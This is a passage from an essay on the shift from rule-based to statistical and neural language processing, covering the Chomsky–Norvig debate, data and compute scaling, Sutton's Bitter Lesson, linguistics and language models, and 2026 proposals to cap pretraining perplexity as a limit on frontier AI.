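Most researchers had switched to statistical methods well before that. Bob Moore, a language researcher at Google, first heard Jelinek speak at an IBM workshop in 1984. He recalls in *Remembering Fred Jelinek* (Chelba, 2010) that he was so used to formal grammars that he was sure Jelinek's statistical approach "could not possibly be useful". He began to change his mind about five years later, at meetings DARPA organised, and eventually adopted the approach himself.

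The linguist Mark Liberman sided against Chomsky early on. In a 2011 Language Log post, *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*, he describes himself as a sympathiser with the "cybernetic underground" in the "wilderness years" of the 1970s and 1980s. He was puzzled by a belief then common at MIT "that counting higher than one was a sign of error".

Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, made the same switch as Moore. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, he says he had spent about 14 years trying to make logical rules work, and saw no one moving in the opposite direction. He quotes the computational linguist Steven Abney, who wrote in 1996 that statistical methods had gone from "virtually unknown" to "a fundamental given" in ten years. Abney added that anyone who could not use the terminology risked being mistaken for kitchen help at the banquet of the field's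 main association. By 2010, in *Data-Intensive Experimental Linguistics*, Abney regarded computational linguistics as a branch of computer science, because most of its practitioners had their degrees and jobs there.

These recollections come from people on the winning side, but their dates are informative. Abney was writing two years after Systran and XLT had competed well with Candide, and ten years before the editorials test. The field therefore cannot have adopted statistical methods because of a clear victory in translation. Researchers had better reasons from speech recognition and smaller tasks such as part-of-speech tagging.

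Martin Kay, a pioneer of computational linguistics, accepted statistical methods but did not share the enthusiasm for them. In a 2005 speech that Liberman's post reproduces, Kay said that resolving an ambiguity often depends on knowing what is reasonable to believe about the world, and that counts of neighbouring words, which he called an "ignorance model", only stand in for that knowledge. His argument is close to Wilks's point about the soldiers and the women, although Kay allowed that such a stopgap might be the best available.

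### A panel remark and an essay

The best-known argument about what the statistical successes meant was between Chomsky and Norvig in 2011. Chomsky answered a question on a panel at MIT in May, and Norvig, who was probably in the audience, responded afterwards with his essay.

When the psychologist Steven Pinker asked about the trend towards learning from huge amounts of statistical information, Chomsky said that it had had some successes and many failures, according to the transcript in Language Log's *Keynote Panel*. The successes he knew of combined statistics with fundamental properties of language. The others counted as successes only if success meant "approximating unanalyzed data", an odd sense of the word that he thought was new in the history of science.

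He said that a researcher could film swarming bees at length, analyse the films statistically, and predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can. The scientists would not care, he said, because they are trying to find out how bees communicate, and they set up experiments to do that. Likewise, enough film of leaves blowing about outside his window would give better predictions than the physics department could, but physicists study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which do not exist in nature.

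Chomsky had used the same examples in an October 2010 lecture, and Language Log's *Straw men and Bee Science* transcribes parts of it. He complained that researchers count approximating a corpus as success without separating the factors that produced the corpus, such as the memory limits that make people avoid deeply nested sentences their grammar allows. The point follows from his 1957 argument about nesting. If a corpus mixes the effects of grammar and memory, a model that fits it closely has not separated them.

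### Prediction

Norvig agrees that engineering success is not the only goal or measure of science. He argues that it is still evidence, though not proof, that a model has something right. He also disputes that treating accurate modelling as scientific success is new. He looked at the titles and abstracts in then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell*, and at the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged that all were more about accurate modelling than insight. He admits that the categories are vague and that he may be biased, so the survey is weak evidence.

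History provides better examples. A reader commenting on Liberman's second post pointed out that Kepler derived his laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's many observations, and Newton later explained them. Liberman himself discussed the bees. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on their communication, began studying them closely because a laboratory scientist had concluded that they were colour-blind, which seemed unlikely to anyone who had watched them around flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded one bee's activities through its 25 days of life. For these scientists, collecting many observations and designing careful experiments were part of the same work.

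This refutes the idea that serious science avoids collecting data from nature. It isn't quite an answer to Chomsky, because Kepler and von Frisch both wanted more than a good fit to the data. Kepler reduced Brahe's tables to three short laws, and von Frisch was looking for the code in the bees' dance.

The results of the 2006 translation contest partly support both Norvig and Chomsky. Systems that translated new parliamentary speeches well must have captured real regularities in French, German and English, as Norvig would expect. But their scores dropped sharply on editorials, so some of what they had captured was particular to one parliament, which is roughly Chomsky's concern about approximating a corpus. Good predictions are stronger evidence about a language when they remain accurate on text unlike the training data.

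### Colorless green ideas again

Chomsky's older objections were to the models themselves. Norvig accepts the 1957 argument against Markov chains, but notes that it does not apply to other probabilistic models, such as probabilistic context-free grammars. In these grammars, rules build a sentence as a tree of nested phrases, and each rule has a probability. Any grammar with yes-or-no rules can be rewritten as a probabilistic one in which every probability is 0 or 1, so adding probabilities cannot make a grammar less expressive.

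Fernando Pereira, later a colleague of Norvig's at Google, tested Chomsky's most famous example directly. His model predicts each word from the one before it, but goes through a set of word categories:

P(next word | previous word) = sum over categories c of P(c | previous word) × P(next word | c)

The model learns its word categories from the text, without anyone specifying which words belong together, much as IBM's alignment program learned its word pairs. If words like "colorless" tend to precede a category that includes "green", then "colorless green" gets a reasonable probability even if the phrase never occurs in the text. Trained on newspapers, the model made "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times as probable as the same words in reverse. To make sure that Chomsky's sentence was not in the training text, Norvig trained a cruder model, without categories, on books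 published from 1800 to 1954, and the ratio was still about 10,000.

Chomsky was wrong to suppose that a statistical model must treat the two strings alike. IBM's smoothing had removed the zero probabilities, and Pereira's calculation shows that a model can also rank the grammatical string higher. But the calculation covers only one pair of strings, and ranking strings by probability does not define grammar. Such models also rate both strings as far less likely than "Effective green products sell well", which Norvig counts as an advantage. But a low probability may reflect bad grammar, an odd meaning or rare words, and one cannot tell which from the number alone.

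### Explanation

Norvig uses a spelling rule to illustrate the value and limits of accuracy. In a corpus of a trillion English words, "I before E" is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because words like "science" and "species" are so common. Only counting could have revealed this. Norvig says that a table of all four-letter sequences might be ten times more accurate, but concedes that it would give no concise insight into how spelling works. That would require knowledge of sounds, syllables and the languages that words came from.

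Norvig attributes much of the disagreement to a split between two cultures of modelling, which the statistician Leo Breiman described in 2001. The data-modelling culture, which Breiman thought included 98% of statisticians, assumes that nature follows a fairly simple process, such as a straight line with random noise, and uses data to estimate its few unknown numbers. The algorithmic culture looks for any function that predicts new cases well, however complicated, and does not expect its form to match the process in nature. Norvig thinks Chomsky's real objection is to the algorithmic culture.

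Breiman objects to simple models because conclusions drawn from a poorly fitting model describe the model, not nature, and because several different models often fit equally well. Norvig applies this to Chomsky's theory that languages differ by a small number of settings, one of which determines whether speakers may drop pronouns. Under this theory, Spanish allows it and English does not, yet English speakers say things like "Can't complain". Norvig argues that languages are contingent results of history, with many exceptions and gradual changes, and that a theory should not stay simple at the expense of the facts.

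That is a fair criticism of a theory that ignores inconvenient sentences. But Breiman's second point also limits what we can conclude from a successful statistical model. If many different models predict equally well, good prediction alone cannot show which one resembles what happens in a speaker's head.

Chomsky explained what he wanted instead in an interview, *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012). In "Instinctively, eagles that fly swim", "instinctively" goes with "swim", although "fly" is nearer and would make more sense. Attaching the adverb to the nearest verb would be an easier computation, but Chomsky says that no language works that way, and he wants to know why. A model could attach the adverb correctly in every sentence of a corpus without explaining this. A probabilistic grammar can represent the same tree, and Chomsky told Katz that there was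 "nothing wrong with probability theory" and that the question was what one used it for. The argument has since moved on to large language models, and Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, blames the troubles of Chomsky's school on its limited social ambitions more than on any lack of rigour.

### How children learn

Whether children learn language statistically is a separate question, because a machine could translate well by a method no child uses. Chomsky told Katz that a newborn immediately picks out the language-related part of the surrounding noise. He argued that an ape hears the same noise and can do roughly the same statistics but learns no language, so the infant must be looking for particular things.

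If the premise about apes is right, general statistical ability is not enough to learn language, but the argument does not show what else is needed. It could be inborn knowledge of grammar, but it could also be special attention to speech or a better memory for sequences. Norvig agrees that people have some innate ability to learn language, but says nobody yet knows whether it is specific to language.

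He does reject one mathematical argument for inborn grammar. In 1967 E. M. Gold proved that a learner who hears only example sentences cannot be guaranteed to identify the right language among all those that context-free grammars can generate. Two years later J. J. Horning proved that probabilistic context-free grammars can be learned from examples, to within any chosen margin of error. Horning's result means that Gold's theorem does not prove that children need an inborn grammar. Children may still need one, because learning that is possible in principle may take more sentences or computation than a child has.

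Chomsky had also objected that no child could learn a billion parameters in a childhood of 100 million seconds. Norvig answers that a learner need not set parameters one at a time, because a smoothing procedure can set many at once. This answers the objection about time, but his own demonstrations used far more words than any child hears, so they are weak evidence about how children learn.

The most useful example came from Chomsky's panel answer. In 1955 he had suggested that infants might find word boundaries by noticing where the next sound becomes hard to predict. The linguist Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables. It works much better if the learner also assumes that each word has only one main stress, so the statistics are useful but depend on a constraint that the learner brings to them.

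## The episode as an argument for scale, 2001–2026

In 2001 most researchers in language processing still trained and compared their programs on a million words or less. Banko and Brill (2001) used a billion in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They were improving a grammar checker at Microsoft and wanted to see how well existing algorithms would perform with far more text before designing a better one.

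The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than", using the words nearby. Any well-edited text shows the right choice, so nobody has to label training examples by hand. Banko and Brill tested four learning methods on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, a source they had kept out of the training text. Each tenfold increase in training text, up to a billion words, raised the average accuracy over ten sets of words by roughly the same amount.

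For most tasks, people have to label the training examples by hand. Banko and Brill therefore also trained ten versions of one program on a million words, used them to label new text, and added to the training data only the examples to which all ten gave the same label.

| Training text | "then" or "than" | "among" or "between" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct answers | 96.2% | 81.8% |
| The same, plus 10 million words the programs labelled | 96.2% | 83.4% |
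| The same, plus 100 million | 97.2% | 82.7% |
| The same, plus 500 million | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| 1 billion words, correct answers | 98.8% | 90.2% |

When the programs were trained on correct answers, a thousand times more text removed two thirds of their errors on "then" and "than" and almost half of those on "among" and "between". Accuracy rose a little and then fell when they were trained on text they had labelled themselves. Banko and Brill wanted the field to spend more effort on large annotated corpora and less on comparing methods on small ones, but they admitted that nobody was likely to annotate the grammar of a billion words by hand any time soon.

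In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira turned this into general advice to stop trying to write elegant theories, accept that language is complex, and rely on data. They also explained why speech recognition and translation had succeeded before tasks that look easier, such as labelling parts of speech. People transcribe speech and translate documents every day for their own purposes, which produces large training corpora, but hardly anyone labels parts of speech except for research.

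### Sutton's version of the history

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), emphasised computation rather than data in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). The essay argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", because computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Over the few years of a typical project, researchers have roughly constant computing power, so they build in what they know about the subject. This helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a method that relies on search or learning overtakes theirs once computers are fast enough.

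Sutton gives four cases. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. For speech recognition, Sutton describes a DARPA competition in the 1970s. Some entries used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, while others used newer statistical methods, based on hidden Markov models, that "did much more computation". The statistical methods won, he writes, and over the following decades statistics and computation came to dominate all of language processing.

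The account is right about the following decades but wrong about the contest. Harpy won in 1976 with a hand-written grammar and without Dragon's transition probabilities. It also used the least computation of the four finalists, about a third as much as Hearsay-II. Hidden Markov models with trained probabilities prevailed in the 1980s, through IBM's work and then Sphinx.

I think it is fair to treat this as a slip of ten years that leaves the argument about learning intact, because the IBM results are better evidence for it than any contest. In the actual 1976 contest, Harpy beat Hearsay-II mainly because its search was more efficient, which fits Sutton's argument. But the result is poor evidence for learning, because Harpy learned only its sound templates and pronunciations.

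### Parameters, data and computation

People use this history to argue that numbers estimated from data work better than hand-written rules, that more data helps, and that more computation helps. These three claims are easy to confuse.

There is good evidence that estimating a system's parameters from data works better than setting them by hand, but the slogan claims more than that. IBM's speech recogniser improved enormously once the group trained it, but it did much worse without the experts' pronunciation dictionary. In translation, rule-based systems were still competitive in 2006.

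More data helped Banko and Brill, but IBM's early recogniser stopped improving after a few hundred sentences, and Google's translator gained nothing from extra text in 2005. Edinburgh's score dropped on editorials, which suggests that the kind of text matters as well as the amount.

The claim about computation is the one Sutton cares about most, and the episode supports it least directly. Systems like Candide certainly needed cheap computing, but none of the main comparisons varied the computing power while holding the method and data fixed. More direct evidence came in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many networks of different sizes and measured their loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. When they divided the computation C well between a larger network and more text, they found that

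loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. How the computation is divided between network size and amount of text matters a great deal. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network with 70 billion parameters using the same amount of computation as one with 280 billion, but on over four times as much text. The smaller network did better on most tests.

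### Where the human work went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that researchers still relied on human ingenuity but now used it to design networks and prepare training data. His main example is the convolutional network, then the standard tool for recognising images. Its designers build in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude.

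Brooks also describes a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know stop signs are red and can recognise red in different light. An engineer could collect and label enough pictures to teach the network the same thing, but he regards that as another way of building in knowledge.

Sutton had already conceded that modern vision systems use convolution, so the disagreement was partly about how much that concession mattered. New evidence soon favored Sutton. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into patches and gave them to a network with far fewer built-in assumptions about images. After training on about 1.3 million pictures, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks. After training on 300 million, the extra data made up for the missing assumptions,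 and the network matched or beat the best convolutional networks while taking less computation to train.

Brooks has a stronger argument when he asks for the total cost. Statistical language processing always depended on human work. Typists transcribed IBM's recordings, parliamentary translators produced Candide's corpus, and annotators in Lancaster marked up a treebank. But this work differs somewhat from writing translation rules, because a translator doesn't need a theory of translation. The same training program can also be used on Arabic or Chinese, unlike a grammar of French. Moving the work from writing rules to producing data can make it much cheaper, at least for languages with plenty of text.

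Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford the computation and that chips were improving more slowly. He was right about who would pay, but those companies have since used far more computation despite the slowdown by buying far more chips.

### Neural networks replace the statistical parts

The statistical systems also had hand-designed parts, and neural networks removed them one at a time. A trigram model treats "cat" and "dog" as unrelated symbols. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, represented each word as a list of numbers that the network adjusted during training. Words with similar uses end up with similar lists, so training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom also raises the probability of one about a dog running in a room. On a corpus of news stories, the network's perplexity was about 8% lower than that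 of the best count-based model. Training took about three weeks on 40 processors, which helps explain why most groups kept using count-based models.

In speech recognition, neural networks first replaced only the part of the hidden Markov model that scores how well a sound fits a state. A 2012 review by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, gives results for recorded telephone conversations. With 309 hours of training speech, the older method got 27.4% of words wrong and the neural version 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6%. Later recognisers dropped the hidden Markov model and the pronunciation dictionary and used a single network to turn sound into letters.

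Translation changed faster. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google used one network to process an English sentence and another to produce the French translation. Their system needed no word alignments, table of phrases or separate language model, and it scored 34.8 on BLEU against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. They gained more than four of the 34.8 points by feeding in the English sentence backwards, which put its first words next to the first words of the translation. Google began moving its public service to neural translation in 2016.

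This mostly extends Sutton's pattern. Neural networks removed the need for IBM's smoothing formula, the assumption that a word depends only on the two before it, and Candide's reduction of verbs to infinitives, just as statistical methods had displaced the linguists' rules. Computation was not the only cause, however. Reversing a sentence takes no extra computation, and in the telephone test a better design was worth more than six times as much data.

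### Language models and linguistics

Large language models are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Their success reopened the 2011 argument between Chomsky and Norvig. In March 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the philosopher Jeffrey Watumull published *The False Promise of ChatGPT* in the *New York Times*. They argued that such programs can describe and predict but not explain, because an explanation must also cover what could not be the case. They added that the programs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as real ones, and therefore cannot explain why human languages take the forms they do.

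Steven Piantadosi, a psychologist at Berkeley, replied the same month with *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He mainly argued that these models learned grammar from text, although nobody had built a grammar into them. He asked ChatGPT for more sentences like "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and it wrote new ones that were grammatical and odd, though not always meaningless.

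This is a serious problem for anyone who held that general learning methods could never acquire grammar from examples. It is less of a problem for a claim about children, who learn from a tiny fraction of the text. Piantadosi acknowledged this gap and pointed to efforts to train models on amounts closer to what a child hears. The charge that the programs cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible has become harder to defend. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have since begun to resolve open mathematical problems. Mathematicians spend much of their time proving that things are impossible.

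*Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), by Julie Kallini and colleagues, tested the claim about impossible languages. The researchers rewrote English text according to rules that no known human language follows, and trained a small model, GPT-2, on each version. Some versions shuffled or reversed words. In another, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came exactly four words after the verb, so a learner would have to count. GPT-2 learned ordinary English better than the altered versions, contrary to what Chomsky and his co-authors had asserted.

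The shuffled versions are weaker evidence than they look, because random shuffling makes text harder for any learner to predict. The counting rule is a fairer test because it is perfectly regular, and the difference was smaller there. Experiments on more languages in 2025 gave conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested twelve and found that GPT-2 mostly, but not perfectly, separated real languages from impossible ones. Imry Ziv and colleagues found that in most cases it learned both equally easily. The claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages with equal ease has therefore been neither proven nor refuted.

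Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald take a middle position in *How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025). They think linguists can learn from the models how much structure a learner can pick up from language use, but that the models do not replace linguistic theory. Researchers can also run experiments on the models that nobody could do on a child. Kanishka Misra and Mahowald, for example, removed every phrase like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. A model trained on the rest still learned something of the construction, apparently from more common related phrases such as "a few days". A linguist had to notice the construction and guess which related ones might matter.

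### Does Sutton count language models?

Many people cite the Bitter Lesson as a reason to build larger language models. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this in a 2025 interview, Sutton was doubtful. He said that language models use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost to a more general one.

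This fits poorly with the 2019 essay, in which Sutton objected to researchers building in their own ideas of how thinking works and praised speech recognisers for "learning on huge training sets", which people had transcribed. If human-written text counts as built-in knowledge, so do IBM's corpora, and speech recognition becomes a much less clear example of the lesson. Otherwise, language models look like one of the best examples so far.

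In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel interpreted the essay as advice to find the techniques that make the best use of growing computation, not simply to use as much of it as possible. He still expected language models to be the first to reach human-level general intelligence, but thought that the systems they later built would follow Sutton's vision.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI

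IBM devised perplexity to compare speech tasks, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed using it to decide when AI developers should stop. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an ability that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large corpus. On this view, a model's perplexity before any later training is a good guide to what it will be able to do.

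OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of the training data. By The Rupture Brief's account, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to resolve open mathematical problems when it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, predicting the next piece of text was like choosing among 2.7 equally likely options at the first figure and 2.1 at the second. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

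The change may come quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The logarithm fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, it would take less than five months to go from 0.76 to 0.70.

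OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on November 30. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Comparing models against a shared limit also requires measuring them on the same scale. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece. Suppose two models both give the right word a probability of 1/4. One treats the word as a single piece and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into two pieces, gives each a probability of 1/2, and has a perplexity of 2, although it predicted the word no better. Measuring perplexity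 per character, as Church and Mercer did in 1993, would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to test their models on the same text.

Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". He had reservations about using it as a limit because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and behave well. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan's figures show the same loss of about 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, but capability scores of 127 and 142.5. The difference came from training after the prediction stage. Kaplan warned that if companies capped only the loss, they would put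 more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would fail to prevent. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of these models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov was unsure that it would hold, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to look for improvements elsewhere.
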